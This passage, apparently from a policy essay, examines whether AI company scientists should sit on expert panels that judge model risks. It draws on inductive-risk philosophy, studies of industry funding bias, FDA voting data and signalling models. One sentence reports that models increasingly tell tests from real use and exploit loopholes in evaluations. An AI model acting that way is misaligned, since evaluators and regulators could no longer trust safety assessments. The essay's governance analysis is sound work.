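The panel should say "dangerous" whenever 1 − p is smaller than 20p, which happens when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should say "dangerous" only when p is above 50%. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), where k is how many times worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

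Two members could agree about all the evidence and both put p at 15%. If one thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that member will call the model dangerous. If the other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, that member will call it safe. Neither has made a scientific error. They will keep disagreeing until they agree on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, or find evidence that moves p below 5% or above 50%.

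The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin argued, roughly, that scientists should report a probability, such as the 15% here, and let the people who use the science, such as ministers, weigh the consequences of error. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of a mistake. She also argues that scientists weigh the consequences of error long before they have a probability to report, in choices that ministers never see.

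One such choice is the standard for statistical significance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a larger or better study reduces both. Larger studies are expensive. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats, and a study with 50 rats at each dose cannot detect a cancer that the dose causes in one rat in a hundred. The early uplift studies had the same weakness because they had few participants. When researchers reported no significant effect, the result partly reflected a method that was more likely to miss a real effect than to raise a false alarm.

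Reading the data involves judgment too. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators relied on it for years. A pathologist re-examined the slides of the rats' livers for the EPA in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The number of tumours changed each time, although the slides were the same. The seven pathologists could not agree even with a new classification system, so they voted, and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

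Douglas argues that a pathologist who counts every borderline slide as healthy accepts a greater risk to public health, while one who counts them all as cancer accepts a greater risk of needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the most heavily dosed rats had other liver damage that identified them. Interpretation matters even more, since countries that assumed dioxin had a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries such as the United States that assumed it had none.

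Douglas says explicitly, however, that wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. Values help settle how much evidence to demand, but they matter little when scientists are nearly certain or when an error would affect nobody outside the laboratory. A company scientist who lowers her estimate from 15% to 3% because her employer is about to launch a product is doing something Douglas rejects.

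If the scientist votes "safe", outsiders may be unable to tell whether she shaded the probability or sincerely thinks that false alarms do great harm. This makes inductive risk an awkward argument for anyone who wants company scientists on the panel. If a panel can't avoid such judgments, it matters more who makes them. Supporters of the split can accept nearly everything Douglas says about the rat livers and still exclude paper industry employees from examining them.

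### Setting the costs in advance

Supporters of the split can also reply that somebody else should set the values openly before the experts judge. A government could announce that it regards missing a dangerous model as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the panel would then apply the 5% threshold whatever its members' own views. American regulators have done something similar for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, treating a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable.

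An advisory forum would be a good place to argue about the number. Companies know what a delayed release costs, and civil society groups can speak for people who would suffer from a missed danger. Neither has to influence the estimate of p. Alternatively, the panel could report the point at which its verdict changes. If p were 15%, it would say that anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm should treat the model as dangerous.

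However, a panel cannot always stop at a probability. The EU panel, for example, has to vote on whether to issue an alert. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but maintains that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Legislators can still make part of the judgment for them in advance. EU legislators chose to tolerate some false alarms when they let the panel issue an alert on reasonable suspicion, without proof.

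Rules made in advance work only for choices that people foresee. Nobody had told the pathologists what to do with each ambiguous liver, and people testing a new model will also get ambiguous results. For example, a participant who made rapid progress may turn out to have had laboratory training. The panel can record how it treated such a case and repeat the calculation the other way. That would expose many value judgments, though probably not those the experts make without noticing.

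### Who draws the line between science and policy

Setting the values first also requires someone to decide which choices are about values. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary of her research on advisory bodies, Jasanoff argues that the line between science and policy doesn't exist in advance, but is drawn by advisers and officials as they work. She found that scientists, officials and interest groups all describe this line in ways that give themselves the right to interpret the science.

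The EPA did this in the late 1970s, when it was reviewing its limit on ground-level ozone. After its official advisers criticised the data and arguments behind the proposed limit, the agency turned to a friendlier committee. It argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy question, which it could settle without its official advisers. The agency was sued and drew considerable criticism. In the next review, it let its advisory committee discuss both the definition and the method of assessing risk, met the committee repeatedly, and won its support. Jasanoff acknowledges that the EPA had also improved its methods by then, so the more open discussion was not the only reason for its success.

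The same dispute could arise over what counts as "real help" towards a weapon. Officials could treat the phrase as technical and let the scientific panel define it, or treat it as policy and define it themselves, perhaps after hearing from companies in the forum. In that case, a narrow definition could make a model look safe without anyone changing the panel's data.

Jasanoff also describes what happened when an agency kept scientists away from policy. The FDA asked three scientists to review the sweetener aspartame in a court-like proceeding. They found that it needed more tests for brain tumours, but the FDA approved it for some uses without waiting. The EPA's staff wanted to ban Alar, a chemical that farmers used to regulate plant growth, as a cancer risk, but an outside scientific panel rejected the animal studies. The agency asked the manufacturer for more tests, which apparently confirmed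 the danger. Environmentalists suspected that industry had captured the panel, and the public trusted an environmental group's assessment more.

Four case histories, including sulfites and ozone, show that a separate panel can be ignored or distrusted, but they cannot prove that negotiation works better than separation. Jasanoff still wants to keep the scientists' role institutionally separate, mainly for symbolic reasons, while letting them discuss borderline questions with officials and interested parties. Her account is therefore a stronger argument against an advisory forum that never talks to the panel than against a panel without company members.

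Jasanoff (2015), *Serviceable Truths*, also sets a different standard for success. Regulators need knowledge that passes scientific tests and supports a reasoned decision, without sacrificing people at risk by demanding impossible certainty. By that standard, a panel would fail if it waited for a perfect uplift study while the model spread, no matter how independent its members were.

### Getting the right science

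The National Research Council, which had published the Red Book, addressed the role of affected people in a 1996 book, *Understanding Risk*. The Red Book had treated risk characterization, the last step of an assessment, as a summary that needed little further judgment. A new committee called this view "seriously deficient" in *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the opening chapter of *Understanding Risk*. It argued that assessors must get the science right and also get the right science, which means studying the questions the decision depends on.

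At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the American government spent billions of dollars studying whether buried nuclear waste would leak. The studies persuaded many technical experts that the site might be acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. They wanted to know whether the country needed a permanent store yet, and why it should go in a region with no nuclear power plants. In East Liverpool, Ohio, the first risk studies of a waste incinerator left out the risks of transport, start-up and shutdown. Officials later ran test burns to reduce the uncertainty, but these only increased the controversy. Some neighbours feared that by the time the results came in, too much money would have gone into the incinerator for the government to refuse it.

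The National Academies' *Principles for Risk Characterization* proposed that affected parties help frame the problem from the start. They should also help choose assumptions where data are missing, because they may know things the experts don't. For the weapons assessment, the panel might plan to test only the version on sale, and a public health agency might ask what would happen if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards.

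Supporters of the split can accept that affected parties may choose the questions before the panel answers them, as regional groups did in the US climate assessment. But the 1996 committee wanted more than "a forum in which interested citizens can be heard". It presumed that affected parties would take part at every step, as "equally valid contributors" alongside the experts, and that anyone who wanted to restrict participation would have to justify it.

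The committee also insisted on protecting the analysis from political and other pressures. That is hard to do with full participation when one party is a company whose product is under review. Unequal funding makes it harder, because a large developer can send a specialist to every meeting and a small charity can't. The committee recommended paying for poorer parties to take part. It did not want this process for every decision. In routine cases, the parties would agree on a procedure once and analysts would apply it many times, which comes close to setting the values in advance.

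### Where the positions part

Supporters and critics of the split disagree on six points:

1. Do ties to industry change what experts conclude? ICCL thinks that nobody can manage a conflict of interest, while ICC thinks that disclosure and personal service ensure impartial work.
2. Can a group be impartial if some of its members are not? Zenner thinks so. EU law tests each member.
3. How much does a panel lose without company members? CCIA calls them essential, while the EU and the Oxford proposal rely mainly on other channels.
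4. Does company influence return by another route, where it is harder to see?
5. Who decides how much evidence is enough? Jeffrey and McMullin would leave it to the users of the science, Douglas thinks scientists cannot avoid it, and the 1996 committee would involve the people affected.
6. Which arrangement do governments and the public trust more? ICC wanted equal representation of all sectors in the UN panel's working groups to make them credible and legitimate. The Oxford proposal kept company employees off its expert committee for the sake of credibility.

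## Whether financial ties change what experts conclude

Most of the evidence on whether company ties change experts' judgments comes from medicine, where companies pay for much of the research and US officials publish transcripts that show how outside advisers voted. A company's money can affect the studies it pays for and how panel members interpret studies, whoever ran them. Moving company scientists to an advisory forum addresses only the effect on panel members' judgment. A panel with no engineers from the developer would still read the developer's own uplift studies, just as pesticide regulators read safety studies that manufacturers paid for.

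### Who pays for the research

Industry ties very strongly predicted what review articles on passive smoking concluded. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine of them concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

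An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose a reviewer without ties has a 10% chance of finding passive smoking harmless, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 88.4 gives odds of nearly 10 to 1, so a reviewer with ties would have a 91% chance. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5, but even the low end would raise 10% to about 65%. Reviewers do much the same work as a scientific panel, since they all interpret the same body of evidence, but few industries have fought a scientific finding as hard as tobacco companies did.

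*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At that second ratio, if 60 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

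Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bad methods, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment), so the flaws these checks look for do not explain the difference. A company can still compare its product with a weak rival treatment, or test only products that it expects to succeed. An AI developer could likewise run a careful uplift study on people who already know so much biology that the model adds little.

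Lundh and colleagues rated their evidence on conclusions as low quality. They also had only four papers on harms, which matter more to a risk assessor than benefits do. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is consistent with anything from a sizeable opposite effect to a near tripling.

The evidence from food research is less consistent. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that studies with meat industry ties were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about meat, though few of the studies had such ties. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covers 67 trials of additives to infant formula, reports no significant link between funder and conclusion. Yet 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials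 (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 with other funders (64%). That gap is about as large as the one in drug research, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

Research on bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen, shows how difficult it is to separate a sponsor's influence from a difference in method. *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) covers the 115 low-dose animal studies published by December 2004. More than 90% of the government-funded studies found significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

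In *Why public health agencies cannot depend on good laboratory practices*, Myers and colleagues (2009) objected that regulators gave industry-funded studies more weight because they followed a formal laboratory standard. Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticized studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that tests designed to meet regulators' guidelines serve a different purpose from exploratory academic work. Because the type of study tends to vary with the funder here, counting results cannot show which of the two affects the findings.

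The dispute also reached an expert panel. According to Scientific American's *Toxicology*, an industry representative found fault with 60 of the roughly 80 studies the panel had considered usable. The share of non-industry studies that the panel accepted then fell from 70% to 30%, and most of those that remained found the chemical safe. Some of the criticism had merit. For example, one team had injected rats with the chemical, whereas people mostly swallow it. But industry had no vote, and it still changed what the panel counted as evidence by making the kind of comment that an advisory forum exists to provide.

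### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug, then makes its own decision. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, most often consulting work or investments. Members sat out only about 1% of the time.

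Lurie and colleagues studied votes at 76 meetings that each had a clear yes-or-no question about one drug. They compared members of the same meeting, who had all seen the same data. Only 23 meetings had both a split vote and a member with a conflict of interest. At these, members with a tie to the drug's maker (the sponsor) or to a competitor were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without such a tie (95% interval 1.03 to 1.17).

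Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the result at any of them. But at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the sample, people who had consulted for the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

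Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, her odds ratios would imply these chances for other members:

- 69% for a member with ties only to the sponsor (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03).
- 64% for a member with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48, so chance could easily explain it).
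- 88% for a member who served on an advisory board for the sponsor and for no other affected company (odds ratio 4.97, p = 0.005).

Lurie and colleagues found no tendency for members with ties to the sponsor to favor its drug; they were 0.74 times as likely as others to vote for it. But that estimate comes from 11 meetings, and its confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.39 includes a rise from 60% to 69% in the chance of a favorable vote.

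*Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* covers a Japanese guideline on gout, for which 8 committee members had conflicts of interest and 18 did not. On one question, 7 of the 8 and 17 of the 18 favoured drug treatment. On another, all 8 and 16 of the 18 opposed it. The members with conflicts were no more in favour of drug treatment than their colleagues, but with only eight of them, a moderate bias could go unnoticed.

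The FDA committees also hear from the public, in open sessions that resemble an advisory forum. At least 37% of the speakers had a financial conflict, a higher rate than among the voting members, and sponsors had flown speakers in on 47 occasions. Patient groups told the committees at least 32 times that they had taken money from a company with a stake in the meeting. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees. The EU forum has the same weakness, since the AI Act does not require forum members to declare their interests.

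### Rivals on the same panel

Pham-Kanter's figure for members with ties to several companies gives only weak support for mixed panels. An academic with grants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have less reason to please any one of them than an engineer who works for one. But the odds ratios, 1.49 and 1.16, are not far apart. A rough calculation from their p-values, which treats the two estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference.

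The argument from group balance also requires members with ties to rival companies to err in opposite directions, so diluted loyalty is not enough. Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely as others to vote for the drug (95% interval 1.12 to 1.28), although a member protecting the competitor's sales would have had reason to vote against it. These members cast 36 votes for the drugs, compared with about 29.5 in a simulation where they voted like their unconflicted colleagues. On a panel with members like these, adding people with ties to a rival would increase the bias.

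One explanation Lurie and colleagues offer is that people with any industry tie tend to think well of industry in general. Competing companies can also benefit from the same expert conclusion. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* describes the panel that created the diagnosis of "pre-hypertension", for people whose blood pressure is slightly raised. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis all sold blood pressure drugs, and each had ties to 8 of the panel's 11 members. A wider diagnosis could bring all three companies more customers.

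Financial ties to several AI developers may do little harm when a panel compares two models, but they are more of a concern when it judges all such models together.

### Advice without a vote

The American College of Chest Physicians, which publishes guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots, has come closest to testing the separation of advice from judgment. For its 2012 edition, the college put a methodologist, an expert in weighing evidence, in charge of each chapter. Specialists with conflicts of interest could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were not supposed to help decide recommendations on which they had a conflict.

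The college applied this rule to intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones. A specialist might have an intellectual conflict if, for instance, a recommendation relied on her own research. Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, analysed the disclosures of 102 panellists. Thirty-seven had an intellectual conflict serious enough to bar them from voting on at least one recommendation for which they had no financial conflict that serious. A rule covering only financial conflicts would have let them vote on those recommendations.

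The panellists settled most recommendations without a vote, but they voted anonymously on nine disputed ones at a final conference in 2011. The organisers told them repeatedly and forcefully not to vote where they had a conflict of interest, but nobody could see who broke this rule. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, measured compliance on eight of these votes. On one, all 14 panellists with conflicts abstained. On the other seven, between 1 in 19 and 1 in 3 of those with conflicts abstained.

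Neumann and colleagues estimated that the improper votes might have changed two recommendations, one on preventing clots after orthopaedic surgery and one on which drug to use to treat clots. This is a worst-case estimate, because they assumed every improper vote went to the winning side.

The guideline cannot show what happens to conclusions when experts with conflicts of interest advise but don't vote, because it had no comparison panel working under ordinary rules and most of the experts who should have abstained voted anyway. It does show that a rule against voting needs recorded votes or someone to check compliance. A separate forum avoids this problem because its members have no vote, but the EU panel still relies on recusal for its own members' declared interests.

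Researchers who later interviewed the participants thought the methodologists' leadership might have influenced the guideline more than the voting restrictions did. An AI panel could likewise ask a statistician with no stake in AI to lead the drafting, whatever rules it sets for company scientists.

Restricting an expert's role on one panel also doesn't end his influence elsewhere. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* describes one such case. The first author of the college's earlier advice on preventing clots, under which most hospital patients qualified for preventive heparin, had received consulting fees or other payments from several makers of anti-clotting drugs. The college restricted his role in the 2012 edition. Three months after that edition came out, a Canadian guide to preventing clots was published with him as first author and part of its funding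 from Pfizer. The article criticises the guide for exaggerating heparin's benefit.

Other medical bodies have adopted versions of the same idea. The American College of Physicians now grades members' conflicts of interest by severity, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Members with serious conflicts leave the room, those with moderate ones may discuss the relevant topics but not vote on them, and those with minor ones take part fully. The chest physicians now try to form panels whose members have no conflicts of interest, according to CHEST's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023).

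Many organisations don't apply rules on financial conflicts of interest in practice. *Management of financial conflicts of interests in clinical practice guidelines in Germany* found that 47 of 67 guidelines had no rule on abstention, and only one documented that members with conflicts had abstained completely from certain votes. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 25 of the 41 organisations that required most committee members to be free of conflicts issued a guideline for which most members disclosed company ties.

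### Industry money in AI research

AI companies fund a good deal of academic research, though estimates vary with what they count. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that 10% acknowledged industry funding between 2018 and 2022. They also cite an earlier finding that 59% of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The second figure is higher partly because it counts any financial tie an author has, not just funding for the paper itself. The 10% is a minimum, since it misses funding that authors did not acknowledge.

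The most careful recent study of undisclosed ties concerns social media research, where Meta, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, hold much of the data that researchers need. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used public records to look for industry ties behind 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from a social media company recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Readers could find a tie in only 20% of the papers. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

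These results are a problem for bodies that rely on declarations of interests. A panel's secretariat could check declarations against public records, but it would miss many financial ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked at the CVs of academic journal editors, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Only 21% of the authors had company ties, but those with six or more papers in these journals almost always did. A panel made up of the best-known people in such a field will therefore include many with company ties.

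*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a prominent article on AI regulation did not disclose the ties that 5 of its 17 authors had to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta.

None of this work tests whether researchers with financial ties reach milder conclusions about risk, and no known study does so for AI. The closest evidence concerns the choice of topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. A company that funds studies of users' mistakes can draw attention away from its product without changing anyone's findings. An AI developer could do the same by funding research on malicious users rather than on its own safeguards.

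### Influence or selection

Almost all of this evidence could also be explained by companies hiring and funding people who already agree with them. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Half say 10% and half say 30%. The developer then hires 20 people from the half that said 10%. Its scientists' estimates now average 10% and those of the other 80 researchers average 22.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

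Excluding the 20 from a panel would raise the expected average from 20% to 22.5%. This makes the panel slightly more accurate if the true figure is 30%, but less accurate if it is 10%, because the rule has then removed people who were right. Excluding people with ties removes an error if the ties distort their judgment. But if companies merely choose experts who already hold views they like, exclusion shifts the balance of opinion, and its supporters need some other reason to think the shift is an improvement.

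Selection could account for several of the medical results, because experts' existing views can affect whether they form ties with companies. A drug company probably invites doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board, which may explain part of the odds ratio of 4.97. Selection also fits the votes of FDA members with ties to competitors, since a general liking for industry would lead them to favour a rival's drug, while loyalty to the company they had ties with would not.

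Funders can influence the experts they select. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares drafts of a literature review funded by the tobacco industry. A Swiss subsidiary of the tobacco company Philip Morris had looked for "independent" consultants to write about second-hand smoke. Executives commented on the first draft, and the conclusions changed before publication. Selection alone cannot explain that change, because the authors stayed the same. This single case is little evidence of how often such influence occurs.

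Selection can also bias a panel, even if every researcher is sincere. A company that gives its data, computing power and money to optimistic researchers helps them publish more, and a panel that recruits prominent scientists will then appoint too many of them.

### Experiments that would settle it

An experiment could test whether loyalty to an employer changes experts' estimates. Researchers would give the same files of evidence about several older models to AI company employees, academics with company grants and academics without them. They would vary at random which developer's name appeared on each file. Each expert would estimate the probability that the model would give someone real help towards a weapon, and state separately how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If employees gave lower probabilities only when a file carried their employer's name, loyalty would be the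 likely cause. If they gave lower probabilities than the academics for every file, they might be biased towards the whole industry, or they might know something the academics did not. To help show who was right, the researchers could use models whose effect on novices others had since measured.

A different study design could show whether funding changes experts' views or companies fund experts who already agree with them. Technology companies already invite academics to apply for grants, so a company could choose by lottery among applicants of similar merit. Independent researchers could ask all of these applicants to judge the same evidence before the draw and again two years later. Because chance would decide who got the money, a gap that opened between the winners' and losers' judgments would be the effect of the grant.

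Either study would need roughly 440 independent votes in each group to detect a rise from 60% to 69%, the effect of a tie to the sponsor alone in the worked FDA example. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The EU panel has 60 members, so its own votes could not answer the question for years.

To test the split between advice and judgment, researchers would have to randomly assign questions to mixed panels or to independent panels with an advisory forum, then score both panels' conclusions against what later turned out to be true. The results would reflect both the knowledge lost by excluding engineers and the bias removed.

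## How much of industry's knowledge reaches a panel it does not sit on

A company in an advisory forum can tell the panel whatever it likes, and the panel must decide how much to believe. In the standard economic model of this problem, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a biased adviser can convey some information, but much less than the adviser has.

### What a biased adviser can get across

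Suppose a panel has to rate how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1. Before it hears from anyone, it considers every value equally likely, so its best guess is 0.5. The developer knows the true value and wants the panel's estimate to be 0.1 below it. It does not want the estimate to be far off, because a catastrophe would hurt the company too. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the figure that side wants. The panel knows about the developer's bias but cannot check anything the developer says.

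A developer that wants the panel to underestimate a risk won't report it honestly. If the panel believed every number, a developer that knew the risk was 0.6 but wanted an estimate of 0.5 would report 0.5. If the panel expected this and added 0.1 to every number, the developer would subtract another 0.1, and soon the numbers would no longer be informative. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the political example of an adviser who favours military intervention but, instead of telling the president so, says that this particular conflict is really serious.

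A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the developer says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7:

1. If the panel hears "below 0.7", it takes the midpoint of that range and estimates 0.35. If it hears "above 0.7", it estimates 0.85.
2. A developer that knows the risk is exactly 0.7 would like an estimate of 0.6. Both 0.35 and 0.85 are 0.25 away from that, so it doesn't care which message it sends.
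3. If the risk is lower than 0.7, the developer prefers 0.35 and truthfully says "below". If the risk is higher, it prefers 0.85 and truthfully says "above".

Dividing the range at 0.5 would not work. The panel would estimate the risk at 0.25 if the developer reported the lower half and at 0.75 if it reported the upper half. A developer that knew the risk was 0.55 would want an estimate of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it would falsely report the lower half.

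Without advice, the panel's average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. The two messages cut it to 0.031. Most of the remaining error occurs when the developer sends the reassuring message, "below 0.7", because it covers a wider range than "above 0.7". A panel should therefore learn more from a developer that admits to a serious risk than from one that denies it.

No set of messages does better at this bias. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, shows that an adviser with bias b can sustain N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For three messages and a bias of 0.1 that comes to 1.2, which is too much. The panel's squared error is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which gives these results:

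| Developer's bias | Most informative messages | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; above 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | below 0.7; above 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | below 0.9; above 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing gets through | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. At any bias, the panel may simply ignore the developer, which then has no reason to say anything useful.

The model also assumes that the developer wants a higher estimate when the risk is higher. A job applicant, by contrast, wants a high rating whatever their ability, so every applicant claims to be a good worker and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A developer may resemble the mildly biased adviser when a catastrophe would ruin the company, and the job applicant when the harm would fall mostly on others.

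The same arithmetic is an argument for letting company scientists write the conclusions. If the developer set the estimate, the estimate would always be 0.1 too low, giving a squared error of 0.01, a third of the panel's error when it only takes advice. The panel's inability to trust the developer adds more error than the developer's bias would.

Supporters of the split can reasonably reply that nobody knows the bias is as small as 0.1. The developer's errors would also all be towards missed dangers, which may be much worse than false alarms. And one company scientist among 20 members does not set the estimate, so her colleagues still have to decide whether to believe her. But the result shows that keeping industry at a distance can add more error than removing its bias takes away.

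### Evidence the panel can check

A more biased developer wants the lowest possible estimate whatever the true risk, so the panel can learn nothing from its unsupported claims. But this developer has run an uplift study that the panel can check, so it can show or withhold the study but cannot falsify it. The study's risk estimate is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

If the panel kept its estimate at 0.5 when it heard nothing, every developer with a result below 0.5 would publish. Only developers with results above 0.5 would then stay silent. Their results average 0.75, so the panel should raise its estimate for a silent developer to 0.75. Developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 would now gain by publishing, which raises the estimate for the rest to 0.875. This repeats until the panel can infer that a silent developer has the worst possible result, and all other developers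 publish.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) call this process unravelling in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* and trace it to economists writing around 1980. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed several interested parties who hold the same information, and found that competition between them can help the listener. Unravelling is a far more hopeful result than the advice model's, since even a developer with an extreme bias ends up revealing what it knows. However, it depends on several conditions, most of which are hard to meet in AI.

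The panel has to know that the study exists, because otherwise it will give a silent developer some benefit of the doubt. Kartik and colleagues' formula shows how much. In this example, if the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has a study, it assigns a silent developer an estimate of 0.59, and the developer hides any result worse than that. The estimate rises to 0.76 at 90% and to 0.91 at 99%. Requiring developers to register every uplift study before running it would therefore bring out many bad results, even if nobody were forced to publish.

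Publishing also has to have few drawbacks for the developer, which may have to prepare the data, reveal methods to competitors, or remove details that would help an attacker. Suppose the developer considers these drawbacks as bad as a rise of 0.1 in the panel's estimate. Then it will withhold any result above 0.8, even if the panel is certain that the study exists. Penalties for concealment encourage disclosure. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

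The panel must be able to tell whether the evidence is sound, because developers can share their real data and still mislead it if the test was poor. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could share an honest study that misses a dangerous ability. To check such a study, the panel may need to run its own tests on the model as well as read the data.

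Finally, when companies don't share information, the panel has to be willing to treat that as a sign of a problem. A scientific body that only summarises published research will find this hard.

Hearing from more parties does not always leave a panel better informed. According to Kartik and colleagues, if neither publishing nor withholding costs anything, the presence of other informed parties makes no difference to what a company reveals. If publishing is costly, each party reveals less when others also give evidence. A company that withholds its results expects the panel to think somewhat worse of it than they deserve, but it also expects other parties' evidence to correct the panel, so it has less reason to publish. The panel can end up knowing less after a new party joins, even one whose interests oppose the company's. If withholding is costly, the effect reverses. The panel then tends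 to think too well of a company that withholds its results, and the company expects other parties' evidence to expose it, so it reveals more.

A forum with 179 members could therefore draw out more evidence or less, depending on whether withholding it has consequences. In both models, disclosure depends on whether the panel can check the evidence, knows what to ask for, and can attach consequences to refusal, not on where the developer's scientists sit. The EU panel can partly attach such consequences through the Commission's formal requests.

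Forum members could still help the panel work out what to ask for. If an engineer at a rival company suggests that a study exists, the panel can ask for the study without having to trust her.

### Engineers inside the ozone panels

The strongest historical case for putting industry inside an assessment comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals which destroy the ozone layer. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the treaty's secretariat, and UNEP's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes three panels that advise its member governments:

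- The Scientific Assessment Panel, which consists of hundreds of scientists, assesses the state of the ozone layer and the atmospheric science.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to health and the environment. Most of its members work on how light affects living things and chemicals.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has about 18 to 22 members and judges which substitutes exist, whether they work and what they cost. Five committees of about 20 experts each do most of the detailed work, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and other chemicals, and refrigeration.

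Industry experts serve on the technology committees as full members, drafting text and taking part in the consensus. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* was clearly written with them in mind, since its list of interests to declare starts with patents on a substance or process under review, followed by shares and jobs in affected companies. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or government. They may not recommend policy, and their reports must reflect minority views.

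People outside the committees have much less access. The rules allow no observers, and only members and people they designate may see drafts. Anyone may submit information, but the committee decides whether to hear them in person. This is almost the reverse of the EU's arrangement, in which company employees have their own forum but no seat on the panel.

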